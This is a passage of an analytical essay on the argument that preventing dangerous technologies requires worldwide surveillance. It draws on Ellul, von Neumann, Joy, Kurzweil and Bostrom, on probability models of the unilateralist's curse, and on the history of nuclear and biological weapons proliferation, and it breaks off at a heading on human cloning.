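# "If it can be done, it will be done": does preventing dangerous technologies require surveillance and repression?

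## The argument and its history

The saying "If it can be done, it will be done" means that someone will eventually build any technology that people are able to build. Scientists, philosophers and critics of industrial society have used versions of it since at least the 1950s. In debates about dangerous technologies, from nuclear weapons to engineered viruses, it supports an argument with four premises about what preventing them would require.

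1. If people can build a technology, someone will build it, unless something stops every capable actor.
2. Norms, treaties and partial controls always leave someone free.
3. So only worldwide surveillance and coercion would suffice.
4. Such a system would be tyranny, as bad as the danger or worse.

A capable actor is a person, group, firm or state with the means to develop or use the technology. Premise 1 adds one exception to the inevitability claim that someone will eventually build whatever people can build. Premise 3 follows from premises 1 and 2. If one free actor is enough to bring a technology into the world, and ordinary controls always leave at least one free, then only a control that reaches everybody can prevent it.

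People who accept the first three premises disagree about what to do. Some add premise 4 and conclude that we should not try to prevent dangerous technologies, because the surveillance and repression required would be no better than the danger. Opponents of a pause in AI development reason this way when they say that a pause would require a police state. Others accept the surveillance because they judge the danger to be worse. The best-known starting point for that view is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, according to which some level of technology will almost certainly devastate civilization unless policing or global governance becomes far stronger.

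One can also reject the choice by denying premise 1 or premise 2, both of which are very strong claims. A single dangerous technology that people permanently held back by less drastic means would refute the argument as a universal rule. The argument could still hold for some technologies, but anyone who claims this has to say which ones and why.

### From restraint to totalitarianism

The argument moves quickly from prevention to tyranny through several distinct concepts. Restraint means not developing or not using a technology that is within reach, whether by choice, agreement or force. Mass surveillance means monitoring a whole population, not only people or sites picked out for a reason. Repression is government coercion to silence or punish opposition, or to deny people basic liberties. Totalitarianism is rule that seeks to control all of public and private life and tolerates no independent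 power.

Each of these can occur without the next. A government can give up its own weapons program without monitoring its population. The United States stopped developing biological weapons unilaterally and without preconditions, which the computer scientist Bill Joy (2000) holds up as a model in *Why the future doesn't need us*. Surveillance can exist in a country where people freely argue about it. In *Promise and Peril*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) noted that American intelligence agencies already used automated word spotting on a substantial flow of telephone conversations, and that Carnivore, the FBI's e-mail monitoring system, had become publicly controversial. Repression is much older than totalitarianism. Rulers burned books and banned ideas for centuries without trying to control all of private life.

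Premise 3 is about coercion, which is different from the tyranny in premise 4. A court that fines a laboratory for breaking a safety law coerces the laboratory but represses nobody. Anyone who holds premise 4 therefore needs to explain how enforcement against people who build forbidden weapons would turn into enforcement against political opponents. This may well happen, and surveillance may make it easier, but it does not follow from the definitions alone.

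### Who said it first

Several people have the credit for the slogan, and the credits are less secure than they look.

The French thinker Jacques Ellul gave the idea one of its fullest early statements in *La Technique*, published in French in 1954 and in English ten years later as *The Technological Society*, according to The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society*. In a later book, *The Technological System*, Ellul argued that competition forces people to adopt new techniques. A person or group that keeps to traditional methods will lose to a power those methods cannot resist, while one that adopts the new technique will win but submit to it for good. Ellul wrote that "there is absolutely no free choice", and that only another technological power can oppose a technological power. He allowed exceptions only as luxuries, such as handicrafts, which survive in rich countries because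 they no longer threaten anything.

This is a serious argument, and it partly supports premise 1. It explains why a technique that gives its users an advantage over their rivals tends to spread once somebody has it. It applies much less to a technique that nobody has yet developed, or to one that would endanger its owner as much as anyone else.

People often credit the phrase "what can be made will be made" to Dennis Gabor, the Hungarian-British physicist who won the 1971 Nobel Prize for inventing holography. The slogan fits badly with his known views. TechRadar's *The best way to predict the future is to invent it* quotes him as writing that "the future cannot be predicted, but futures can be invented". *Inventing the Future*, a 1971 article in the journal *Management Decision*, summarized Gabor's book of the same name as arguing that people are largely free to choose how they shape their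 environment. If Gabor did coin the phrase, he probably meant it as a complaint about his era and not as a law.

Hasan Ozbekhan's version was certainly a complaint. Ozbekhan, a planning theorist, used "can" implies "ought" as the subtitle of the System Development Corporation's *The Triumph of Technology* (1967). The phrase reverses an old maxim of moral philosophy, that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Ozbekhan argued that a society in awe of its technology starts to treat the possible as a duty. His remedy, described in the abstract, was for planners to establish norms first and then assess feasibility in light of them, which would free policy from "expediency".

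By the 1990s scholars of media and technology called this family of ideas the "technological imperative". Chandler (1995), in *Technological or Media Determinism*, defines it as the doctrine that because we can do something, we ought to do it, must do it, or inevitably will do it in time. These are three separate claims. Ozbekhan was attacking the first, that we ought to. The anthropologist Jacques Soustelle made the second, that we must, when he said of the atomic bomb that "since it was possible, it was necessary". Premise 1 is only the third, that we will, so a person can accept that a weapon is coming while thinking that nobody ought to build it.

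Chandler also repeats the most quoted version, "technological possibilities are irresistible to man", and credits it to the mathematician John von Neumann at second hand, from a 1971 book by the historian of technology Lewis Mumford. The sentence does not appear in von Neumann's well-known essay on the subject. The closest line there concerns climate control and other coming powers: "once such possibilities become actual, they will be exploited." That claim is narrower because it is about the use of powers that people already have. In the same essay, von Neumann flatly rejected Ozbekhan's "ought", twelve years before Ozbekhan named it, writing that what could be done "is no index to what should be done".

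### Von Neumann's case against bans

Von Neumann's essay (1955) matters more than the slogan because it sets out reasons. In 1955 *Fortune* commissioned prominent people to imagine the next twenty-five years of American progress. Ellenberg (2025), in *Americans to Celebrate*, names the politician Adlai Stevenson and Chief Justice Earl Warren among them. Von Neumann had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos and was by then a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission. In its note introducing his essay, *Fortune* described his temperament as "constructive pessimism".

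Von Neumann argued in *Can We Survive Technology?* that technology had outgrown the planet. Since the eighteenth century, industrial societies had absorbed the strains of new inventions by spreading over more territory and joining into larger political units. By 1955 they had no more room to spread into, and the newest inventions affected the whole earth.

His most striking example was control of the climate. The dust from the eruption of Krakatoa in 1883 stayed in the stratosphere for about three years. Had it stayed for fifteen, he reckoned, it might have cooled the world by six degrees Fahrenheit, and the last ice age was only fifteen degrees colder than the present. People might also warm a region by spreading thin layers of colored matter over its ice, at a cost of the same order as building the railroads. But any knowledge good enough to hold off a hurricane would also be good enough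 for climatic warfare. He thought the danger came from technological power itself rather than from any one perverse invention.

Von Neumann then dismissed what he called a "pseudosolution", the banning of whichever technologies look especially harmful. He gave several reasons.

He argued that technologies and the sciences beneath them depend on one another so closely that, in the long run, only stopping all technological progress would hold any one of them back. Useful and harmful techniques are also too closely related to separate. Governments had worked hard to keep secret military science apart from open science, but the separation never lasted longer than perhaps half a decade. He expected that any attempt to divide a field into useful and harmful subjects would probably fail within ten years. Keeping a military secret for a few years may still be worthwhile, but a ban on a dangerous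 technology has to last to be effective.

The next problem was enforcement. Because a forbidden technique is so closely related to profitable ones and also has military uses, whoever breaks the ban gains an advantage over everyone who keeps it. The ban would therefore have to apply worldwide, and only a world authority of great scope and perfection could enforce it. Von Neumann observed that such an authority could exist only if international problems had already been solved, so it could hardly be the means of solving them.

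He thought the most important reason was cultural. Prohibiting invention, which he considered hard to separate from prohibiting scientific inquiry, contradicts "the whole ethos of the industrial age". He found it hard to imagine his civilization accepting such a restraint unless the feared disasters had already happened. Even the world wars had not caused enough disillusionment for that, since industrial life had recovered with remarkable vigor in the worst-hit areas.

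Von Neumann already makes most of the modern argument. He gives reasons for premise 2, that partial controls leave someone free, and for premise 3, that only worldwide enforcement would work. He does not argue for premise 4, that the world authority would be a tyranny, and says only that nobody could set one up in time to be useful. He also does not conclude that people should give up. He would have preferred to eliminate war, but doubted that fear of destruction would be enough to do it, and fell back on new political forms and "a long sequence of small, correct decisions".

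Some of these reasons are stronger than others. The cultural one is an observation about the mood of 1955, which he acknowledged a catastrophe could change. He was right that the sciences are intertwined in basic research, but governments can still restrict particular technologies. Two weapons may rely on the same physics while only one requires a rare metal and a large factory, and a government can restrict the metal without restricting the physics. He was also confident that people would exploit climate control once they had it, but nobody has yet taken deliberate control of the world's climate, so that prediction remains unconfirmed.

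Von Neumann made too little of his evidence about secrecy. If classification holds for five years, governments can delay a technology even when they cannot stop it. *Can we survive technology by John von Neumann*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disagrees with him because he seems to regard differential technological development (slowing dangerous technologies and speeding protective ones) as doomed. A five-year delay falls short of a permanent ban, but it could be long enough to build a defense.

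### The exchange of 2000

The dispute took its present shape in the spring of 2000, when Joy, a cofounder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published his essay in the April issue of *Wired*. He worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building devices from individual atoms and molecules) and robotics. The products of all three might copy themselves, so one accident or attack could grow without limit.

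Joy also thought that the new technologies would enable many more people to do great harm. Building a nuclear weapon took rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons programs tended to need large-scale activity. The new technologies would need neither rare materials nor large facilities, so individuals or small groups could use them with knowledge alone. Joy called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

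Joy considered two alternatives before proposing his own solution. Escaping into space, he thought, would abandon most of humanity, and the same dangers might follow those who left. Defensive shields seemed to him as dangerous as the threats. The nanotechnologist Eric Drexler had proposed an immune system of tiny machines to protect the biosphere, but Joy replied that nothing could prevent such a system from attacking the biosphere itself. He instead proposed what he called relinquishment, which meant giving up the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

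Joy's evidence that this could work was the American renunciation of biological weapons. By his account, the United States acted out of sound self-interest. Creating the weapons would take enormous effort, but rogue states and terrorists could then copy them easily, so the country would be safer if it never developed them. International conventions against biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993) followed.

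Joy acknowledged that verifying a ban would reduce privacy and freedom of action, and he expected strong resistance. A ban is harder to verify, he wrote, when forbidden work is harder to tell from legitimate work. In 1945 the two were fairly easy to tell apart, because military and commercial nuclear technology were reasonably separate and instruments could detect the radioactivity from a test. Military and commercial uses of genetics and nanotechnology are harder to separate, and private companies would pursue both fields everywhere. Verification would have to resemble the regime for biological weapons "but on an unprecedented scale", and would have to cover computer networks as well as physical sites. Joy also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and report violations, even at great personal sacrifice.

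On May 7, 2000, Max More published a hostile answer to Joy, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*. More was a philosopher at Extropy Institute, an organization of transhumanists, who favor using technology to overcome human biological limits. He called relinquishment unworkable and unethical. Joy had written of what might follow "if we could agree, as a species", and More answered that six billion people would not agree to forgo technologies that promised them medicine, wealth and military strength. He argued that the world had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though they are terrifying and comparatively easy to detect. He concluded that relinquishment by consent was a "utopian fantasy" and that adding coercive enforcement would turn it into a "frightening dystopia".

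That sentence states premise 4, and More did not defend it at greater length. He pointed to methods used by past opponents of free inquiry, such as book burning and state control of science. But near the start of the essay he had left for a separate response the charge that relinquishment would end in authoritarian control and fail anyway. He argued that a partial ban is worse than none, because it disarms responsible people and leaves the technology to those "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". He concluded that open societies should develop the technologies faster and work on defenses.

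Part of the disagreement was about values, which evidence about enforcement could not settle. More argued that delay would mean more people dying of diseases that the new technologies might cure. He added that even if relinquishment improved humanity's odds of survival, it would not necessarily be the most ethical choice, because he considered mere survival inadequate. Someone who believes that will reject a broad ban even if a few inspectors could enforce it without troubling anyone else.

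Kurzweil published his own rebuttal on October 23, though More had already borrowed from an earlier statement of his objections. Kurzweil agreed with Joy about the dangers and often defended him against people who thought the technologies impossible, but the two disagreed about how much to give up. Giving up all technology was the program of Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, and Kurzweil thought it neither desirable nor feasible. He thought giving up a whole field such as nanotechnology was hardly better. Many separate groups were moving toward nanotechnology for their own reasons, as part of a general trend toward smaller components, so a government could not close it like a single project. Any company or nation that dropped out would commit "economic suicide". Kurzweil even quoted Kaczynski, with some embarrassment, on the impossibility of keeping the good parts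 of technology and discarding the bad, which is close to von Neumann's claim that the sciences cannot be separated.

A broad ban, he continued, would push the work underground, out of reach of ethics and regulation, and would give terrorists and other irresponsible people a monopoly on deadly expertise. This prediction about who would keep working under a ban is much more plausible for the technologies Joy feared, for which small groups would need only knowledge, than for a technology that requires a large and visible plant.

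Kurzweil did accept what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. One of his examples was a proposal by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded, that nanotechnologists not build anything able to copy itself in a natural environment. Another was a ban on self-copying devices that carry their own instructions for copying. In Ralph Merkle's "broadcast architecture", each device would have to get those instructions from a secure central server, whose operator could refuse to send them. Like Kurzweil, More was willing to see dangerous designs given up voluntarily where safer ones existed, though he warned that reckless developers would ignore even that.

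Alongside these rules, Kurzweil wanted regulators, defenses tailored to each technology, and computer-assisted surveillance by the police. He cited computer viruses as an encouraging precedent. Defenses had kept pace with them, and he estimated that the damage they did was less than a tenth of one percent of the benefit of computers and networks. He acknowledged that computer viruses seldom kill anyone, but replied that society would respond far more intensely to something that did. That response would presumably include far more surveillance, which makes his reply less comforting than he intended.

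So both men expected surveillance. Joy wanted it to verify a ban, and Kurzweil wanted it because there would be no broad ban and many people would have dangerous knowledge. This is a problem for anyone who uses the four premises to argue against prevention, because the argument assumes that a society which allows a dangerous technology will at least keep its privacy. Kurzweil wanted to allow most such technologies, and he did not expect privacy to be kept.

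Joy and Kurzweil were not far apart in practice. In 2005 they co-wrote an editorial objecting to the publication of the 1918 influenza virus's genome.

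## What "it will be done" could mean, and why it might be true

The words "it will be done" can express at least five different claims about a technology that people are able to build:

- People ought to build it.
- Someone will try to build it.
- Someone will succeed.
- Many people will use it.
- It will happen soon.

The history of making gold shows that people can try to do something long before anyone succeeds, and that success need not lead to wide use. Alchemists tried for many centuries to turn cheaper metals into gold and failed. Physicists managed it in the twentieth century by bombarding atoms of other elements with particles, but the process costs far more than the gold is worth, so nobody makes gold that way to sell it.

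The case against prevention depends on the claim that someone will succeed. For an engineered virus that spreads from person to person, one success might be enough for a catastrophe. But a pesticide that poisons rivers does serious damage only if many farmers spray it, so the case also depends on the claim that it will be widely used. That claim is harder to defend, because a government can regulate farmers long after chemists have developed the pesticide. And if the first success is four centuries away, ordinary controls can do a great deal of good before they fail.

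The claim that people ought to build whatever they can is invalid as a general rule. Technology influences what people value, and a new weapon or machine can make them feel that they have no choice. But this is true only if they want something it provides, such as keeping up with a neighbor's army. Someone who does not want that, or who wants something else more, can refuse. What people should do therefore always depends on what they value, not only on what is possible. The rule would also contradict itself, because a government that can build a weapon can often also dismantle the factory that would make it, and it cannot have a duty to do both.

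The prediction that someone will succeed could still be true, because nearly everybody may hold the values that favor a technology.

### The technological completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) stated the prediction more carefully as the technological completion conjecture. Under this conjecture, if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". A technology is possible in this sense if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints.

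The conjecture is about capabilities, so it gives no reason to expect that anyone will build a particular design. For example, carrying passengers across an ocean by air is a capability that people could have obtained with either airships or airplanes. Blocking one design may therefore not prevent a dangerous capability, because other designs may still provide it. Bostrom also noted that people who obtain a capability may never use it.

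He believes the conjecture because he thinks general progress makes neglected technologies easier to develop. Better instruments and understanding may eventually make a technology so easy that even a tiny effort will produce it. He compared research to pouring sand into a large box. Where people pour determines where the first piles form, but if they keep pouring, the sand fills the whole box.

Bostrom described two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be too difficult for people to reach, however long they worked. Or people might be able to develop the only technology that provides some capability but never do so, even as they continue other research. Advocates of restraint hope for the second possibility, and the comparison with sand does not rule it out, because sand reaches every corner of a box only if no corner has been walled off.

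Popular versions of the conjecture are often stronger than Bostrom's original. EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* describes it as covering all technological capabilities that the laws of physics allow, omitting his qualifier "important basic". Bostrom was more cautious, and wrote that a person might find the underlying idea plausible without believing the conjecture is strictly true.

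Taken strictly, the conjecture is also a problem for people who would accept worldwide surveillance. If it is true, a world police force could not keep an important capability from ever being developed while the rest of science carried on. Only a general halt to technological development could do that, which is close to what von Neumann thought, and the police could at best control who used the capability. Bostrom did mention that a general halt might come about under a very stable political system that had greatly increased powers of surveillance and population control and chose to keep things as they were.

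### Independent inventors

The oldest evidence for inevitability is that different people often invent the same thing at about the same time. In 1876, Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent a few hours before Elisha Gray reached the patent office. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Potter (2025) adds that the incandescent lightbulb, the integrated circuit and the jet engine each had two independent inventors. Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 such cases in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* and concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor.

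Lemley writes in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that surveys of hundreds of significant new technologies show that two or more teams independently invented almost all of them at nearly the same time. The sociologist Robert Merton proposed in 1961 that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", and that a discovery made only once is the exception that needs explaining. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, which quotes Merton, gives the example of the chemist Henry Cavendish. Many of Cavendish's discoveries were still unknown after his death, and other people made them again.

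But a list of coincidences does not show how common they are. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy reviewed attempts to measure the rate and found it fairly low. In Hagstrom's 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% had lost a discovery to someone else at least once, but their answers imply a chance of only about 2.5% per project. Hill and Stein found a rate of 2.9% in structural biology, where a central database lets researchers see when two teams have worked on the same protein. In American patents the rate was about 0.02%.

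Clancy then asked what would happen if a researcher dropped an idea. If somebody else has a 2% to 3% chance of publishing it each year, there is a 54% to 67% chance that nobody will publish it within twenty years. The history of mathematics during the Cold War is consistent with this. Soviet and American mathematicians, isolated from each other by politics, developed different subjects, and the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis got help from a Soviet colleague with a problem that had stumped him for twenty years.

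The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to, because most research projects are minor, while the famous lists contain major inventions. Clancy concludes that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big. A powerful weapon would be such an idea, so the low average rate is not very reassuring.

The bigger weakness is what people infer from the lists. The lists show that losing one inventor seldom stops an important invention. If Bell had given up in 1875, the world would still have had telephones. But Bell and Gray both expected to profit, and nobody was trying to stop either of them. We can infer little from their race about a technology that most of the people able to build it would be afraid to build, or could not get the money or materials to build. The lists also cannot include inventions that nobody made.

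### Competition between states and firms

Ellul describes a process of selection when he claims that groups which refuse a powerful technique lose to groups that adopt it. States that neglect military technology risk conquest, and firms that neglect a cheaper process risk bankruptcy. Over time most survivors are adopters, and others copy them out of fear. Nobody has to want the overall result. Even if each ruler is free to refuse a weapon, it may still spread around the world because the rulers who refuse it do not last.

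This explains how technology can seem to have a direction of its own even though people make every decision. Selection takes time, however, and its effect should be weak where there is little competition. A state with no dangerous neighbors can safely ignore a new weapon, and a firm with a secure monopoly can ignore a new process.

Competition best supports the inevitability claim when each of two rival states is better off with a weapon whatever the other does. Both will then build it, although both would prefer a world in which neither had it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. But a weapon may be so dangerous to its owner that each state wants it only if its rival has it. Each will then hold back as long as it is confident that the other is holding back too.

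Mistaken suspicion could still start a race in the second situation. But the remedy would be good information about what the rival state is doing, which requires much less than controlling everyone in the world.

### The unilateralist's curse

Competition can lead selfish actors to build something that leaves everybody worse off. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that well-meaning actors can do the same.

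Suppose several actors could each take a step that would affect everyone, and all of them want only the common good. Each estimates the value of the step and takes it if the estimate is positive. The most optimistic actor then decides for everyone. Even if the average estimate is accurate, the highest is usually too high, and the error grows with the number of actors. Auctions have the same problem, since the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated what the prize was worth.

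In the simplest model, each actor's estimate is the true value plus a random error. If the true value is negative, each actor has some probability p of wrongly judging it to be positive. With N actors, the probability that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, p is about 16%. The probability that somebody goes ahead is then about 50% with four actors and 97% with twenty.

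In one of their examples, any of twenty technologically advanced countries could cool the planet by releasing sulfate particles. Armstrong (2016) thinks most cities could probably afford to do this, so someone would almost certainly start, even if most of the world thought it a terrible idea. The curse has also caused real harm. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia before 1859, when a grazier, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two for hunting. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

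The calculation assumes that actors trust their own estimates and ignore what everyone else's inaction implies. A more thoughtful actor would reason that their decision matters only if nobody else acts. In that case, the others have probably judged the step to be harmful, and they are just as well informed. So the actor should become more cautious.

This can make a large difference. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers researchers who must each decide whether to publish a paper that is equally likely to be good or harmful. Suppose there are fifteen researchers, and each one's impression is right 75% of the time. If they all follow their impressions, a harmful paper has about a 99% chance of being published. If they all take into account that nobody else has published, a researcher with a favorable impression publishes only about 15% of the time,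 and the chance that a harmful paper is published falls to about 43%. Adding more researchers never brings that chance close to certainty in this model. But it is still high, and a majority vote would do much better.

Real people are somewhere in between. Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *It Only Takes One*, ran eight experiments with participants who included elected policymakers, doctors and AI researchers. People usually acted alone too often, as the curse predicts. But they also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, which made them more careful when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. A weapon that only five governments can build fits those conditions much better than a virus that thousands of biologists can make.

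Bostrom and colleagues propose simple norms for people who cannot be expected to do the mathematics. One is to hold a vote among everyone able to act and then obey the majority. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. Such norms can work without surveillance when people share a goal, but they do not stop someone who wants to cause harm or who votes and then ignores the result.

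Having more actors makes an invention more likely only if each can act alone. Bostrom and colleagues observe that the unilateralist's curse works in reverse when any one actor can block a project, as each permanent member of the UN Security Council can with its veto. If a laboratory needs parts from five suppliers, and each independently has a 30% chance of refusing, there is an 83% chance that at least one will refuse.

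### How likely is "eventually"?

The same kind of calculation can test the inevitability claim over time. Suppose that N actors could build a technology and that each has a probability p of doing so in any given year, independently of the others. The chance that one actor holds back for one year is 1 − p. The technology remains unbuilt after T years only if all N actors hold back every year, which has probability (1 − p)^(NT). The chance that someone builds it within T years is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^(NT).

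If ten actors each have a 2% chance per year of building a new weapon, the chance that at least one builds it within twenty years is about 98%. This is the intuition behind the slogan, and it is sound, but the result depends on the yearly probability. At 0.1%, the chance over twenty years is only 18%, and it takes about four hundred years to reach 98%. Nobody can look at a government and tell whether its yearly probability is 2% or 0.1%, so much of the confidence on both sides of this debate comes from a guess about that number.

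If the probability is above zero and never changes, the formula's result approaches certainty over time. People who say "eventually" usually mean something like this. The conclusion does not follow if the probability falls.

The hazard is the chance that someone builds the technology in a given year if nobody has built it before. Suppose the total hazard from all actors starts at 1% a year and declines smoothly by half every decade. Added up over the whole future, it comes to about 0.144. Even with unlimited time, the chance that anyone builds the technology is then 1 − e^(−0.144), or about 13%.

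So "it will eventually be done" follows only if the hazard, added up over time, grows without limit. Bostrom stated the same condition when discussing whether civilization could rise and collapse in cycles forever. He wrote that any pattern with some chance of ending in each period will end "with probability one" unless that chance converges to zero quickly enough.

Even if someone is certain to build a technology eventually, it could take an extremely long time. Suppose the chance that someone builds it in a given year, if no one has yet, is 1% in the first year, 1/2% in the second, 1/3% in the third, and so on. These chances add up without limit, so someone is certain to build it eventually. But it would take about 10^30 years for the chance that someone has built it to reach 50%, and the universe is only about 10^10 years old.

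So the inevitability claim depends on whether the hazard rises or falls over time. It rises when equipment gets cheaper and more people learn the necessary skills, as Joy feared would happen with biotechnology and as Bostrom's comparison with sand suggests. It falls when a safer substitute removes the reason to build something, or when a taboo strengthens with age. Both can happen to the same technology, and no general law determines which effect will be stronger.

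The assumption of independence matters just as much. Capable actors read the same research and watch each other, so they often hold back or go ahead together. Suppose there is an 80% chance that all ten actors come to see a technology as suicidal and never build it, and a 20% chance that they don't, in which case each has a 10% chance of building it each year. Each actor's average yearly probability is still 2%, but the chance that someone builds it within twenty years is now about 20%, compared with 98% when we assumed independence.

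Shared fear can also push everyone toward building a dangerous technology. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that splitting uranium could produce a chain reaction and an explosion of unprecedented power. He vowed to tell nobody, and Bostrom and colleagues think it plausible that other physicists kept quiet for similar reasons. When war broke out, Rotblat feared that Germany was working on a bomb, so he confided in his colleagues and set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after deciding he had overestimated the German threat.

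## Technologies that were possible: what was built and what was not

Researchers can count the governments that have built a weapon, although they cannot observe the yearly probability that a government will build one. Five technologies offer a rough test of the claim that whatever can be done will be done: nuclear weapons, biological weapons, human cloning, human embryo editing, and mirror life, meaning organisms made from mirror images of the molecules in all known living things. These five are not a random sample. People argue about them because they are frightening, and frightening technologies attract more opposition than most.

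### Nuclear weapons

The atomic bomb came within reach in 1939, when physicists realized they had split uranium, and the United States exploded one in July 1945. The claim that whatever can be done will be done held for the first bomb, although building it took a world war and about two billion dollars.

The claim fits the spread of nuclear weapons less well. On March 21, 1963, President John F. Kennedy told reporters he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and fifteen or twenty by 1975. In 1975 there were six, or seven counting India, which had exploded a device the year before but had no arsenal. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) now lists nine: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel.

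Kennedy said this would happen "unless we are successful", while arguing for a ban on nuclear tests. His forecast therefore described what would happen without restraint, and even then some of the countries he had in mind might not have built nuclear weapons.

Lack of ability only partly explains why so few countries have built nuclear weapons. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said that by some estimates forty or more countries knew how to make them. Scholars usually count about thirty states that at least explored the idea, and only ten have built a bomb.

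Sweden, for example, started nuclear weapons research in the 1940s and later stopped. It was a neutral democracy within easy range of Soviet bombers, and it had the engineers and uranium to go further. Swedes argued about the bomb in public for years. Officers worried that it would use up the budget for conventional forces, and many Social Democrats opposed it outright. In 1968 Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspection of their nuclear material. The United States had discouraged a Swedish bomb, but the Swedes mostly decided for themselves.

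Other countries stopped their nuclear weapons programs under pressure. In the 1970s the United States called its alliance with South Korea into question until South Korea canceled the purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium. Taiwan closed its program in 1988, after a senior nuclear official who had been informing the CIA defected. Libya gave up its program in 2003 after years of sanctions. South Africa, which had gone furthest, built six bombs and dismantled them shortly before the end of apartheid.

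Most of the states that built nuclear weapons after 1963 had an enemy they feared and no ally they fully trusted. Treaties and sanctions did not stop them. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Premise 2 is correct for these states, because partial controls left them free enough to build the weapons.

Some of the coercion was severe. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment plants. The United States justified its 2003 invasion of Iraq partly by weapons programs that no longer existed, and the war killed more than a hundred thousand people. Any assessment of nonproliferation should include those deaths. But governments aimed these measures at other governments and at particular plants. Their efforts did not stop the number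 of nuclear states from rising from four to nine, but nobody had to monitor the world's population to keep it at nine.

This restraint may be weakening. All nine nuclear-armed states were modernizing their arsenals in 2025. Kristensen and Korda estimate that there were 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. The German broadcaster DW reports that Sweden and Finland, which used to support disarmament as militarily non-aligned countries, have drastically changed their nuclear policies since Russia invaded Ukraine and they joined NATO.

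### Biological weapons

Several governments had built biological weapons before they agreed to ban them, so this case tests whether people can give up something they know how to make. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced the American program, a decision Joy later held up as a model. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons, but it has no inspectors.

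The Soviet Union helped draft the convention, signed it, and then greatly expanded its own program. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise, and the whole program employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments had suspicions but little proof until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the program in 1992.

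This was a very bad failure, and it supports premise 2 more than premise 3. The Soviet state already watched its citizens about as closely as any government of its day, but this did not prevent the violation because the government was the violator. Surveillance would have helped only if outsiders had been able to carry it out.

More and Kurzweil both warned that bans leave dangerous work to the least responsible people, and Kurzweil added that bans push the work underground. The Soviet biological weapons program was already secret before the Biological Weapons Convention, so the ban did not drive it underground. Kurzweil was closer to the truth in warning of a monopoly on deadly expertise, since the United States had stopped its program and the Soviet Union had not. Nixon could accept that risk because the United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

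Working underground also makes a weapon harder to build. Much of the skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and by working beside someone who has it, and which they cannot fully write down. For *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American bomb designers, who described relying on judgment that took years to develop. They also noted that the Soviet, British, French and Chinese programs all took longer than the Manhattan Project, even though they knew from the start that a bomb would work. The British struggled even though some of their scientists had been at Los Alamos.

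MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that the world could to some extent "uninvent" nuclear weapons if the designers retired without training successors, because later builders could not simply follow old documents and would have to rediscover much of what the designers knew. If an invention consists partly of living people's skills, a long enough pause will destroy that part. People who say that we cannot put the genie back in the bottle usually assume that an invention consists only of information.

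Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2014) applied the idea to biology in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, using interviews with former Soviet and American weapons scientists. She found that secrecy had hurt the Soviet program. Managers divided the work among institutes whose staff could not talk freely to each other, so skills passed slowly between them, and moving production to a new site took years even when experienced people moved with it. Weapons scientists did best when they could work together openly for a long time, which clandestine groups can seldom do.

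The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best-known private example. In the early 1990s it had plenty of money, its own laboratories and members with scientific training, and it tried several times to spread disease in and around Tokyo. No deaths from those attacks are recorded. In March 1995 the cult used nerve gas on the Tokyo subway and killed thirteen people. Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011) and concluded that the cult had found chemical weapons much more accessible than biological ones.

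This history is less reassuring than it sounds. Aum failed because it lacked skill, not because the police stopped it in time. The Soviet program was inefficient but still produced weapons in quantity. Skilled people also work legally in defensive research, which the convention allows. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the army's biodefense laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001, though a National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove it. The need for tacit knowledge also protects us less as companies build more of the skill into machines and services that anyone can buy.

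### Human cloning

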